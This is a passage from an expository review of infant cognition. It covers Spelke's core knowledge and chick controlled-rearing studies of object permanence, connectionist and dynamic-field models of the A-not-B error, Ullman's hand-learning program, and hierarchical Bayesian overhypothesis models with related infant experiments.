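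Some experiments on continuity have failed to replicate when researchers used videos. Spelke suspects that editing breaks up the motion and that children now see people and things appear from nowhere on screens all the time. She may be right, but these explanations need testing.

### The argument for innateness

Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, calls a system innate if it is "present and functional on the infant's first effective informational encounters" with the things it represents. This definition specifies when the system must be present but not how it got there, and it leaves room for experience before birth.

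Her argument has three premises: human newborns already show some of these abilities, animals show them without the experience needed to learn them, and humans and these animals inherited the same mechanisms from a common ancestor. If all three are true, the best explanation is that human infants do not learn core knowledge from what they see after birth.

The evidence from newborns has improved since they failed the original rod test. Valenza and co-authors showed in 2006 that newborns perceive a partly hidden rod as complete if it moves in rapid jumps, like an object under a strobe light. Slow, smooth motion is hard for newborns to see, which would explain the earlier failures. Izard and co-authors played newborns sequences of syllables while showing them arrays of objects. The newborns looked longer at arrays that matched the sequences in number than at arrays that didn't, as long as the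 two numbers differed by a factor of three.

However, newborns can do very little, and most of the evidence about human infants comes from babies with months of experience. With other species, experimenters can control what a young animal sees, a method called *controlled rearing*. An early example used the *visual cliff*, a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, both covered with glass for safety. Rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light. Kittens reared in the dark walked onto both sides at first, then began to avoid the deep side over the next few days as their vision matured. They had not learned this from falling, and everything they had experienced implied that the deep side was safe.

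However, Adolph and Schmuckler (2024) point out in *What we don't know about what babies know* that Eleanor Gibson, who invented the visual cliff, eventually decided that animals learn to avoid drops. To avoid a cliff, an infant has to see depth and also learn which drops her own body can manage.

### What newly hatched chicks expect

Most of the controlled-rearing evidence about objects depends on *filial imprinting*, the process by which a young bird forms a social attachment to an object, usually a parent, during a sensitive period around hatching (McCabe, 2019, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*). The bird learns what the object looks like by exposure alone, and afterwards recognises and approaches it. Chicks will also imprint on a red ball or a moving shape on a screen. They can walk soon after hatching and want to rejoin the object, so an experimenter can hide it and see where they go.

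Giorgio Vallortigara's group in Italy pioneered this approach. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, used imprinting to show that chicks recognise a partly covered object. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, tested objects that were completely hidden. After the imprinting object disappeared, each chick faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could have concealed the object, even if they had never touched or pecked it. This is hard to reconcile with Piaget's view that an animal has to act on objects to form a concept of them, at least if that view extends to birds.

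Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) automated the method in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and put each in its own chamber with a display screen at each end. For four days, the only object a chick saw was a red shape moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, so it never saw one thing pass behind another. The food was loose grain, because a heap of grain does not keep its shape as an object does.

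In the tests that followed, a chick started each trial by walking up to the red shape. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor. On some trials, the shape moved behind one of them. On others, a screen slid in front of the shape and then returned to its place, taking the shape with it. The shape stayed hidden for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time beside the correct screen when the shape had moved, and seven did when the screen had moved. The preference was weak by the second minute.

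In a second experiment, another eight chicks watched the shape disappear behind a screen. For four of them it always reappeared from behind the same screen, and for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite one. Each chick saw thousands of these events over four days. A chick that had learned the second pattern should have gone to the opposite screen in the tests, but all eight spent more time at the screen where the shape had disappeared.

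Each group had only four chicks, but they averaged more than 1,600 trials each, and the effect was significant in every chick. A more serious worry is that the chicks in the second experiment may have just gone to where they last saw the shape. This would not explain the trials in the first experiment in which a screen carried the shape away, or how Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks chose between screens of different sizes. But neither of those experiments exposed chicks to a world that contradicted object permanence, so the evidence that chicks have object permanence is better than the evidence that they cannot unlearn it.

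If the chicks did resist thousands of counterexamples, their prior was extreme. In Bayesian terms, they behaved as if they assigned zero prior probability to hidden objects jumping from place to place, or as if their hypotheses didn't include it. Wood and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a critical period for learning how hidden objects behave had already closed.

The chicks did need some experience. Wood and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence. The chicks in the first experiment had never seen anything hidden, but they had spent four days watching something move smoothly. Chicks are also not so good at using the direction a ball was moving to predict where it will come to rest out of sight, according to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the species.

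### From chicks to babies

The argument depends on chicks and human infants having the same mechanism. Both can recognise partly hidden objects very early in life, but babies at first appeared to need about four months, which seemed to count against a shared mechanism. In *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it*, Vallortigara (2024) attributes the apparent delay to humans being born with immature senses, whereas chicks hatch with mature ones. Human newborns showed the ability when they were tested with strobe-like motion.

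Spelke regards a response to that motion as a mark of processing in the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex. Its counterpart in birds, the optic tectum, is the main structure that represents objects in chicks. She suspects that all core knowledge resides in such structures, but to her knowledge nobody has imaged them in chicks or human infants during the relevant tasks. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that structures with a shared origin are not necessarily the same. Bird wings and human arms are homologous, but their bones differ in important ways.

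The chick experiments show that an animal can have object permanence without ever having seen one object hide another. This removes the main reason for thinking that human infants must learn it from such events, although they might still learn it that way.

### How children get beyond the core

Many animals share core knowledge but never learn algebra, so core knowledge cannot be the whole of human knowledge. Infants represent quantity in two ways. The object system tracks up to about three things individually, and the number system estimates the size of larger sets, so neither can represent exactly seven. Hyde and Spelke found different brain responses to the two in both infants and adults. For small arrays, the response grew as the number of dots went from one to three. For arrays of 8 to 24 dots, the response did not depend on how many there were, but it did reflect a change in number.

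Carey (2024), in *The role of language in transcending core knowledge*, restates her answer from *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She calls it *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A child first learns a set of words by their relations to each other and fills in their meanings later. For number, the child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" like a rhyme. She gradually connects the first few words with small sets that she can already hold in mind. She then notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and she extends this to later words such as "seven", which get their meanings from their places in the list.

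The final generalization needs its own prior. Three or four examples fit any number of rules about what the next number word means, so the child must already prefer the rule that continues in the same way. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, argue that Spelke's account of number also omits an innate system that represents exactly one, two and three. On Carey's view, by contrast, an infant tracking three boxes has a symbol for each box but none for "three".

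Carey's theory also predicts that children should be quick to learn words for things that core knowledge represents explicitly, such as objects, and slow to learn words for relations that it leaves implicit. Many two-year-olds say "same" and "different", but Carey reports that almost none of them understand the words as relations. Fewer than half of three-year-olds do, compared with about 80% of four-year-olds.

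Spelke gives language a broader role. The core systems compete for attention, so an infant cannot easily combine what they represent, but a sentence can combine words for objects, people and numbers. Words can also make up for a gap in the object system. When two toys appear one at a time from behind a screen, infants of around nine months expect to find two objects there if they hear "Look, a truck" and "Look, a duck", but not if they hear "Look, a toy" both times.

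Evidence about number also fits. Some studies found that deaf adults who had to invent their own signs had a limited grasp of exact numbers, though these adults have often missed out on more than words. Preschool games that exercised only the core number system brought no lasting improvement in school mathematics. Games that connected sets and shapes with words and symbols worked better than words and symbols alone. Spelke accepts that it is still unclear whether language causes the wider changes in infants' thinking at around one year.

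### Whether core knowledge is perception, and whether it can change

Carey thinks that Spelke's middle ground between perception and belief does not exist. She considers core knowledge a kind of perception because it represents things as a map or a picture does, with no symbols for "not", "all" or "same". Scholl reaches a similar view from research on adult vision, which follows many of the same rules about objects. If they are right, infants' innate grasp of objects is more like a way of seeing than a set of beliefs.

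Spelke admits that this is the simplest explanation of the similarities, but she thinks it fails for the systems that represent places and people. Animals find their way to destinations they cannot see, and infants remember relationships between people who are not in the room. Her reply is convincing for those two systems, but the object system may still be perceptual.

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, question whether core knowledge is fixed. They showed adults and preschoolers a few events that broke its rules, such as a ball going through a wall. Both groups then became more likely to predict further violations. They gave up rules about agents more readily than rules about objects, and often tried to explain how the ball got past the wall, for instance by suggesting a gap beside it. Spelke replies that the participants' explicit beliefs changed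 but their core system did not. This is possible, but she could explain any change this way. Liu and Xu propose testing this by distracting people who have accepted the violations. If a fixed system survives, these people should go back to ordinary predictions.

### What "innate" leaves unexplained

Moore and Lewkowicz make the most fundamental objection, which is that calling an ability innate or "core" does not explain it. They accept that it is worth knowing what newborns can do. But every trait develops through interactions between genes and their surroundings, which include other cells, hormones, sounds in the womb and the brain's own activity. Natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, but it does not build the trait in any individual. They also cite the psychologist Daniel Lehrman, who warned in 1953 that rearing an animal without a particular experience can show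 that a trait probably does not depend on that experience, but cannot show that the trait depends on no experience at all. They think that calling an ability innate discourages researchers from looking for the process that produces it.

Spelke answers that they define learning too broadly, as any change in function that results from experience. Under that definition, a concussion from a fall would count as learning if it changed how someone thinks. She counts a system as learned only if information about the things it represents shaped it. She adds that no experiment could meet their demand to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until it is ruled out, because ruling out stimulation from the heartbeat would require an animal to live without one.

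Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Lehrman's warning does not weaken the main conclusion from the chicks, since Wood and colleagues withheld the experience from which a chick would most obviously learn that hidden objects persist. That conclusion is the important result for someone who wants to know what a learner assumes when the data start to arrive. It is much less useful for producing the same assumption in another learner, which requires knowing the mechanism.

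In *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus*, Reid (2024) looks for this knowledge before birth. Fetuses move their eyes in response to light on the mother's abdomen, and they may learn from their own movements. Spelke doubts that they learn much from light, because rats and chicks kept in darkness until they are tested see at least as well as human newborns. She thinks the most important experiences before birth come from inside the brain.

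Wood and colleagues describe how this could work. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that travels along a continuous path, so it resembles a moving object. A learning rule called *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* adjusts the connections between neurons according to the order and timing of their firing, which favours patterns that persist over time. In simulations, networks with both the waves and this learning rule developed useful priors for visual tasks without any visual experience. Wood and colleagues suggest training artificial networks in a similar "prenatal" phase.

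Nobody has yet shown that retinal waves give chicks or babies object permanence. If they do, object permanence would count as innate under Spelke's definition, even though a learning rule produced it from the brain's own signals.

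## Constructivist accounts of how infant knowledge develops

Constructivists start by asking how a brain comes to have object permanence, which psychologists who call it innate still have to explain. Constructivists kept Piaget's central claim, that children build concepts out of simpler abilities and experience, but abandoned his timetable for when they do so. Mareschal and Johnson (2002), for example, grant that young infants perceive objects in more sophisticated ways than Piaget allowed. Most constructivists also abandoned his uniform stages, since the same infant can pass one test of a concept and fail another on the same day.

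### Weak and strong representations

The gap between looking and reaching is the best-known case. Baillargeon and colleagues had blamed infants' difficulty in combining two actions. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this by teaching seven-month-olds the action first. Twelve infants learned to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The experimenter then put a screen between the infant and the far end of the towel. Sometimes the screen was transparent and sometimes it was opaque, and on half the trials there was no toy. Out of seven trials of each kind, the infants completed the pull this often on average:

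| Screen | Toy | No toy |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Opaque | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Infants had to pull the towel in the same way whether or not they could see through the screen. When they could see through it, they pulled much more often for a toy than for nothing, but when they couldn't, the toy made little difference. The sample was small, and another ten infants never learned to pull the towel reliably. However, two further experiments, in which infants pushed a button instead, had similar results. Trouble combining actions therefore can't be the whole reason infants fail to search for hidden objects.

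Munakata and colleagues proposed that knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. An infant's representation of a hidden toy may be strong enough to affect looking but too weak to drive a reach. On this view, infants can behave as if they followed a principle of object permanence without representing that principle, just as planets move according to Kepler's laws without representing them.

They demonstrated the idea with a small *recurrent* neural network, whose internal units receive their own previous state along with each new input. At each moment t, the network turns the input x into an internal state r, and uses r to predict the next input:

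r(t) = f(E·x(t) + R·r(t − 1))

predicted x(t + 1) = f(P·r(t))

E, R and P are sets of connection strengths that start at random values, and f keeps each unit's activity within a fixed range. Training adjusts the strengths to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual input.

The inputs represented a scene in which a barrier slid in front of a ball, stayed there for a while and slid back. While the barrier covered the ball, the input contained only the barrier, so R had to carry any information about the ball. Munakata and colleagues measured how much more strongly the network predicted a ball when there was one behind the barrier than when there wasn't. This difference grew gradually over training, and at every point it was larger for short disappearances than for long ones. Infants show a similar pattern in the A-not-B task. Those under seven and a half months err after delays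 of less than two seconds, while one-year-olds can still search correctly after more than ten.

Reappearances alone can't establish that the ball existed while it was hidden, but Munakata and colleagues also examined the network's internal units. They subtracted the activity pattern for the barrier alone from the pattern for the barrier and ball together, which left the part that represented the ball. As training went on, this part became increasingly similar for hidden and visible balls, although training rewarded only correct predictions.

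To model reaching, they attached a second output to the same internal units. It started learning later than the prediction output and at a tenth of the speed. Partway through training, the prediction output was sensitive to hidden balls while the reaching output was sensitive only to visible ones, roughly as in seven-month-old infants. When they then froze the reaching connections, reaching for hidden balls still improved about as much as in an intact network, because the internal representation kept getting stronger. When they froze the representation instead, reaching improved less and remained poor after long delays.

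The same idea explains why infants reach for objects in the dark at a younger age than they search under covers. In the dark, they see nothing where the toy was. When a cloth covers the toy, they see the cloth instead, which may override a weak representation of the toy.

Munakata and colleagues concede that an innate principle combined with improving memory could also account for much of this, but they object that such a theory doesn't explain why memory improves. The objection is fair, but in their network a stronger representation is largely one that lasts longer, so their proposal looks more like a mechanism for the memory explanation than a rival to it. They also accept that looking and reaching might depend on separate representations in different visual pathways.

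### Reaching back to A

Infants begin to make the A-not-B error at around the age when they begin to search under covers. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their co-workers explained the error without mentioning an object concept. Smith and Thelen (2003), in *Development as a dynamic system*, describe development as change in a system of many interacting parts, none of which controls the rest. They argue, for example, that no programme for crawling exists in the genes or the nervous system. Infants begin to crawl when they are strong enough to get onto their hands and knees but too unsteady to walk, and they stop when walking works better.

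Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, applied this approach to the A-not-B error with a *dynamic field*, which represents how strongly an infant is inclined to reach in each direction. The standard equation for such a field is:

τ · du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

Here u is the activation for direction x at time t, and τ sets how fast it changes. S is the input, and h is the resting level to which activation returns without any input. The last term is the influence of other directions. The function σ counts mainly those with activation above a threshold, and w determines their effect, so that nearby directions raise each other's activation and distant ones lower it. As a result, only one peak of activation tends to remain, and the infant reaches in that direction.

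The field has three sources of input: the constant sight of the two covers, the sight of the experimenter hiding the toy, and a memory of previous reaches. On the first A trial, hiding the toy produces a burst of activation at A, and the infant reaches there. That reach leaves a trace that makes the next reach to A more likely, and the trace builds up over the trials. When the experimenter hides the toy at B, activation at B rises sharply but soon fades, while the trace at A persists. At the end of the delay, the experimenter brings the box within reach, which raises activation everywhere, and the infant usually reaches to the location that was already closer to the threshold.

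If this is right, changing any of the inputs should change the error. Smith and Thelen report that experimenters can make the error appear or disappear by altering the delay, the number of earlier reaches to A, or how eye-catching the covers are. Infants who reach immediately after the toy disappears at B usually reach correctly. Infants even make the error when no toy is hidden. In *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching* (2008), the experimenter waves one of two objects that both stay in full view. After several trials at A, infants typically reach for A again when the experimenter has just waved B.

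Changing an infant's posture or the weight on its wrists between the A and B trials can prevent the error. In one experiment, infants sat for the A trials and stood, with support, for the B trial. Infants of eight and ten months then searched correctly, as twelve-month-olds do. In another, infants wore wrist weights only for the A trials or only for the B trial, and they also avoided the error. Smith and Thelen conclude that the memory behind the error is partly a memory of how the reach felt. These results are hard to explain on Piaget's account, because a change in posture or wrist weights would not give an infant the concept of a lasting object.

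The model also explains why infants outgrow the error. A higher resting level h lets the peak at B sustain itself through the delay. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory A not B*, describes a wheeled robot controlled by such a field, with coloured markers in place of toys. With h at −11, the robot turned correctly to B when there was no delay, was at chance after two seconds, and went back to A after three. With h at −7, it was still correct after 11 seconds. The model also reproduces infants' mistakes on A trials, where they reach to B about 22% of the time, compared with 18% in the simulation. Each of these mistakes leaves a trace at B that makes a correct reach on the B trial more likely.

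### Other explanations of the error

The psychologist Adele Diamond had attributed the error to weak memory combined with an inability to suppress a practised reach. In her commentary *Looking closely at infants*, she objects that Thelen's group had modelled a task that differed from A-not-B in several important respects, and had dismissed the role of the prefrontal cortex too easily. The first objection is stronger for the experiments without a hidden toy than for the one that changed the infants' posture, since Smith and Thelen describe the infants in that experiment as watching an object being hidden at B.

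Munakata and colleagues point out that infants make the error after only watching the toy being hidden and revealed at A. Diamond's account has trouble explaining this, because these infants have no practised reach to suppress. The dynamic field model has trouble too, unless watching or planning leaves a trace as reaching does. Diamond had noticed that infants sometimes look at B while reaching to A, as if they knew the right answer, but Ramos and colleagues describe the comparisons between looking and reaching versions of the task as mixed. Dunn and Bremner recorded when infants looked up at the experimenter after a search, and concluded that the infants did expect to find the toy where they had searched.

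Munakata later modelled the A-not-B error as a competition between two kinds of memory trace. *Active* traces are patterns of activity that an infant has to maintain, such as a representation of the toy at B. *Latent* traces are changes left by earlier experience, such as a readiness to return to A. In this model, infants stop making the error when their active traces become strong enough to override the latent ones. The account is close to the dynamic field account but gives the body a smaller role.

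Topál and co-workers suggested in 2008 that the experimenter misleads the infant by making eye contact and talking while she hides the toy at A, because she then seems to be teaching the infant that toys go there. In their experiment, 81% of infants made the A-not-B error when the experimenter communicated with them, 48% when she sat side-on and did not communicate, and 41% when they could not see her. Dunn and Bremner note that the last two figures are close to the 50% that random searching would produce. The experimenter's odd behaviour may have distracted these infants rather than prevented a misunderstanding.

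There is evidence for several of these causes, and they are compatible with each other. The dynamic field is the best framework for combining them because it can include each one as another input, but this flexibility also makes the framework hard to refute.

### A small bias that starts a long course of learning

Recurrent networks and dynamic fields have no machinery specific to any domain. Thelen and Bates (2003), in *Connectionism and dynamic systems*, present this as a strength and propose both approaches as candidates for a general theory of development across domains. Other constructivists propose that infants have slight attentional biases specific to particular domains and learn the rest.

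John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed the best-known example in 1991 to explain how newborns can prefer faces when they know so little about them. In Munakata and colleagues' summary, a system beneath the cortex turns the infant towards faces, and the cortex then learns from what the infant sees. Over months or years, the cortex's representations become specific enough to distinguish individuals, expressions and gaze directions. Experience seems to be essential for the cortical part. *Modelling Infant Development* (O'Doherty, 2026) cites an animal study by Arcaro and colleagues, which found that brain regions specialised for faces do not form unless the animal sees faces. Imprinting in chicks similarly combines a ready-made tendency to approach with learning about what the chick approaches.

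*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) implemented this kind of theory as a program. Infants learn early to recognise hands and follow what they do, although hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out in an image. The program learns to find hands in unlabelled video, starting from a rule for detecting *mover events*, in which something moving makes something stationary move or change.

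The rule divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and reports an event when four things happen in one cell:

1. The cell looks the same for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell and leaves it within a second.
3. The cell is stable again for at least two seconds.
4. It looks different from how it looked before.

If a hand takes a cup from a table, the cell that contained the cup now contains bare table, and the rule detects an event. A ball that rolls past leaves the cell unchanged, so the rule detects no event. The rule does not require a concept of a hand, a cup or even an object.

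The program cuts out a larger square around each event, follows whatever moved for two seconds, and treats these images as examples of a single category. Most of them are hands. Ullman and colleagues compared the rule with more general ways of choosing what to learn from, counting how many of each method's 2,500 best candidates were hands:

| Method of choosing | Hands among its candidates |
|---|---|
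| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

A standard classifier trained on the mover images was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands in the test videos, mostly hands grasping things. The program learned to recognise more hands by using two detectors to train each other. One recognises hands by their appearance, and the other finds them by following the body from the face through the shoulder and arm. The appearance detector learns new hand shapes from hands that the body detector finds at the end of familiar arms, and the body detector learns new arm positions when the appearance detector finds a familiar hand. After three rounds, the program performed nearly as well as the same detectors trained on hands that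 people had labelled.

The program next learns to estimate gaze direction. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so at the start of each mover event the program finds the face and stores its image with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face is looking, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages their directions, giving closer matches more weight. It was nearly as accurate on people it had not seen before as two human observers shown the same images. The test somewhat favoured the program, because Ullman and colleagues excluded images that both observers had misjudged by more than 30 degrees.

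The result also bears on Piaget's emphasis on the infant's own actions. Ullman and colleagues trained a detector on video of an adult's own hands, filmed from beside the head. Only about 15% of its detections of freely moving hands in video of other people were correct, compared with 97% for the detector trained on mover events. Video of other people handling things was thus much more useful for training than video of one's own hands. However, the comparison leaves out what infants learn from the feel of moving, and all the training came from about an hour of video, much of it staged.

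### How the body orders what infants see

An infant's body also determines what the infant can learn from, and in what order. O'Doherty notes that young infants see poorly, spend most of their time on their backs, and see the same few faces and objects very often. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes recordings from lightweight cameras worn on infants' heads. In the first months, the view changes slowly, and faces, ceilings and other large, stable things fill much of it. Once infants can sit, reach and crawl, they see objects close up and from many angles, and the view changes quickly.

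This order could work as a curriculum, with easy material first. The Indiana researchers tested this by training self-supervised models on the videos in developmental, reversed or disrupted order. Such models learn without labels by predicting parts of their own input. The researchers then tested how well the models recognised actions and objects. They conclude that the natural order is a useful inductive bias, but the project page gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Comparing different orders of the same videos is the right test because it separates the effect of order from that of content.

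Blurred vision may help in a similar way. O'Doherty describes networks that were trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later. The blur made their units combine information over larger areas of the image, and they became better at classifying faces. Children whose congenital cataracts are removed later in childhood gain sharp sight but have lasting difficulty with the arrangement of features in a face. One proposal is that they have this difficulty because they missed the blurry stage and began with vision that was too sharp. But they also missed months or years of ordinary seeing, which could explain the difficulty even if blur has no benefit.

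Handling objects can't explain everything infants see in them. O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and found that the visual cortex already distinguished many of the categories. Infants of that age have not begun to reach for things or move around. They have had two months of looking, though, so the finding is stronger evidence against theories that rely on handling objects than against learning in general.

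### What the modellers put in

In *Nativism, Empiricism, and Knowledge*, Spelke (1998) complained that many researchers, including Munakata's and Thelen's groups, preferred the most radical form of empiricism, the view that encounters with objects wholly shape how infants represent them. She argued that the evidence had not ruled out any position between that view and its opposite. The models give her some support, because each begins with part of what it is supposed to explain.

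Munakata's network receives a scene already divided into objects, with separate units for the ball and the barrier. It never has to work out which surfaces belong together, which is much of what four-month-olds do when they see a rod behind a block. Munakata and colleagues call this a simplification and do not claim that infants have the information innately. They also built in the delay in reaching, so the model shows that a single representation could produce the gap between looking and reaching, but not that reaching must come later.

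The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that networks like this one learn too narrowly. Munakata and colleagues agreed that theirs would fail if the barrier came from the other side. They trained it on 30 objects and tested it on five new ones, and it did almost as well on those. But the new objects shared input units with the familiar ones, which made the test fairly easy. They replied to Marcus that infants have far richer experience than the network, and that animals raised seeing only horizontal lines behave as if they were blind to vertical ones. They expected a network with an infant's experience to generalise well if it also had considerably more structure than theirs. Researchers can now begin to test this with models trained on children's head-camera video.

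The results from newly hatched chicks are harder for this model to explain. The network learns to expect hidden balls to reappear by repeatedly seeing them do so, but chicks that had never seen one object hide another still went to the correct screen. Munakata and colleagues allow that a newborn's initial connections might already make it behave as though objects persist. The chick results are therefore compatible with their view that knowledge is graded, but their model's way of acquiring that knowledge is not the only one.

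In the dynamic field model, the "older" robot does better because the modellers raised h. Smith and Thelen suggest that crawling, finer control of the hands and practice at the task strengthen infants' memory for locations, and they cite evidence that crawling does so. The model takes the stronger memory as given instead of deriving it from these changes.

Ullman's program has the most built in: the mover rule, the ability to track a moving patch, a face detector and a link between faces and hands. Its designers already knew that hands matter and chose a rule that finds them. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument depends on it, since more general methods found hardly any hands. They think some starting point specific to the subject is necessary but can be much simpler than the concept it leads to. They leave open whether infants are born with the mover rule or learn it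 early from something simpler still. Their theory also makes the falsifiable prediction that infants who repeatedly watch a mechanical device move objects should come to expect of it what they expect of a hand.

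## Bayesian accounts and priors that are learned

Bayesian psychologists often ask whether a starting point like the mover rule is itself learned. In their view, a learner has beliefs at several levels of abstraction, and the beliefs at each level act as the prior for the level below. A learner can therefore acquire one prior from experience while relying on another that is innate, so whether a prior is innate or learned must be determined separately at each level. Because the proposal is mathematical, researchers can calculate what experience a learner would need.

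### One marble from a new bag

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described someone who empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and the rest only white. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, she can be fairly confident that the others in it are black too, because she has learned that the marbles in each bag tend to be the same color. Without that knowledge, one marble would usually be weak evidence about the rest. Goodman called this kind of general belief an *overhypothesis*. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use the term for any abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses a learner considers at the next level down.

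Their model of the marbles has three levels:

1. Each bag has its own proportion of white marbles, θ.
2. Two numbers describe the bags in general. β is the average proportion of white across all of them, and α is how mixed each bag tends to be. When α is small, most bags are nearly all one colour. When α is large, each bag resembles the average.
3. A final number, λ, describes what the learner expects α to be before opening any bags.

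This is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*. The learner sees only marbles and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ, α and β together. Kemp and colleagues fixed λ in advance.

With two colours, the prior for a new bag is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a = αβ and b = α(1 − β). After w white marbles and k black ones, the probability that the next is white is:

(a + w) / (a + b + w + k)

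In a Beta(a, b) prior, a and b act like counts of marbles the learner has already seen. If each past bag held only one colour, and half the bags were white, they support a small α such as 0.1, which gives Beta(0.05, 0.05). After one white marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is white is then 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. If past bags were evenly mixed, they support a larger α such as 10, which gives Beta(5, 5), and the probability after one white marble is only 6/11, or about 0.55.

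A learner can work out which of these two priors to use by drawing two marbles from each of several bags:

| Two marbles from one bag | Probability under Beta(0.05, 0.05) | Probability under Beta(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Different colours | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each matching pair is 1.75 times as likely under the first prior, so ten matching pairs from ten bags would give an undecided learner odds of about 270 to 1 in favour of one-colour bags. One mismatched pair would cut those odds to 27 to 1. Drawing only one marble from each bag would teach the learner nothing about α, because both priors make black and white equally likely on the first draw. When Kemp and colleagues divided 64 marbles among different numbers of one-colour bags, their model most strongly supported the conclusion that bags in general are uniform when the data were two marbles from each of 32 bags.

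The model can also support firm conclusions about bags in general before it supports them about any particular bag. In one simulation, it was given two marbles from each bag: 22 mixed pairs, five white pairs and five black pairs. Two marbles are weak evidence about a single bag, but together the pairs were good evidence that most bags are mixed. Kemp and colleagues suggest that some abstract knowledge may seem innate only because children learn it so fast. Infants might learn that objects are cohesive, bounded and rigid before they know much about how any one object looks or moves.

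Even the newly hatched chicks might have learned from watching one object move smoothly that objects in general follow unbroken paths. That would also explain why chicks raised with a jumping object did worse. But to learn this way, a chick would already have to treat visible and hidden motion as the same kind of thing, just as the marble learner has to assume that the new bag is like the old ones.

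### Learning that names go with shapes

Kemp and colleagues applied the model to the *shape bias*. By about 24 months, a child who hears a name for a new object extends the name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. Linda Smith and her co-workers had taught this bias to younger children in 2002. Over eight weeks, they gave 17-month-olds two objects from each of four made-up categories. The two "zups", for example, had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

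Afterwards, the children saw one of the training objects and chose which of three others shared its name. They picked the one with the same shape 88% of the time, and 70% of the time when the object and name were new. In a second experiment, the figures were 66% and 65%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Children do not normally pass the test with new objects and names at 19 months. The trained children also learned more object names outside the laboratory.

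Given the same eight objects, the model preferred the matching shape in both tests. An extended version learned to group solid things by shape and non-solid things by material, and inferred that there were two such kinds. But Kemp and colleagues described each object to the model by its shape, texture, colour and size, so it had to learn which of these features mattered, but not the features themselves.

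The model also got one result wrong. When the experimenters said "here is one, here is another" instead of naming the objects, the children did not extend the shape rule to new categories. The model predicts that they would if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, or that a better model would give names a special role.

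### Statistical inference in infants

If infants learn overhypotheses, they must be able to draw conclusions from small samples. Xu and Garcia (2008) tested this ability in six experiments with eight-month-olds. *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics* (Bownds, 2008) reproduces their description of one. The infants first saw that a box could hold mostly red ping-pong balls or mostly white ones. On each test trial, the experimenter shook the closed box, shut her eyes and took out five balls, either four red and one white or the reverse. She then opened the box. Infants looked for an average of 9.9 seconds when its contents made the sample unlikely and 7.5 seconds when they made it likely.

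Denison, Reed and Xu give the ratio of colours in the box as nine to one. If the box holds many balls, a sample of four common balls and one rare one is 729 times as likely as the reverse, so the infants needed only a rough sense of proportion to tell the outcomes apart. They might also have been reacting to the colour mismatch between a mostly white sample and a mostly red box, but the difference in their responses disappeared in a control experiment where the balls came from the experimenter's pocket. Denison and colleagues found that six-month-olds passed a similar test and that infants of four and a half months did not.

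Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, tested overhypotheses directly, using a version of Goodman's bags. An experimenter took four objects from each of three boxes. The objects in each box had the same shape but different colours, such as four balls from one box and four cubes from another. She then took a star from a fourth box, followed by either another star or a ball. In a control condition, the ball came from the first box, where balls belonged. A second experiment swapped the roles of colour and shape. The nine-month-olds' average looking times were:

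| Rule and condition | Second object matches | Second object differs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, all from the fourth box | 11.3 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Shape, odd object from the first box | 11.1 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Colour, all from the fourth box | 8.7 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Colour, odd object from the first box | 10.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

The control infants saw the same final displays, so a preference for mismatched objects can't explain the results. Dewar and Xu ran a third experiment, with nothing taken from the first three boxes, to rule out the possibility that infants expect any two objects from one box to match, whatever came out of the others. They concluded that the infants had formed an overhypothesis. The statistical evidence was only moderately strong (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03 for the difference between conditions), but the same pattern appeared for shape and for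 colour, which makes it less likely that the infants were relying on a ready-made rule about shape.

By preschool age, children can act on such beliefs. In an experiment described in *A Tale of Three Platforms*, they saw a varied sample from one container and a uniform sample from another, then had to find a ball of a new colour. They chose the container with the varied sample 72.5% of the time.

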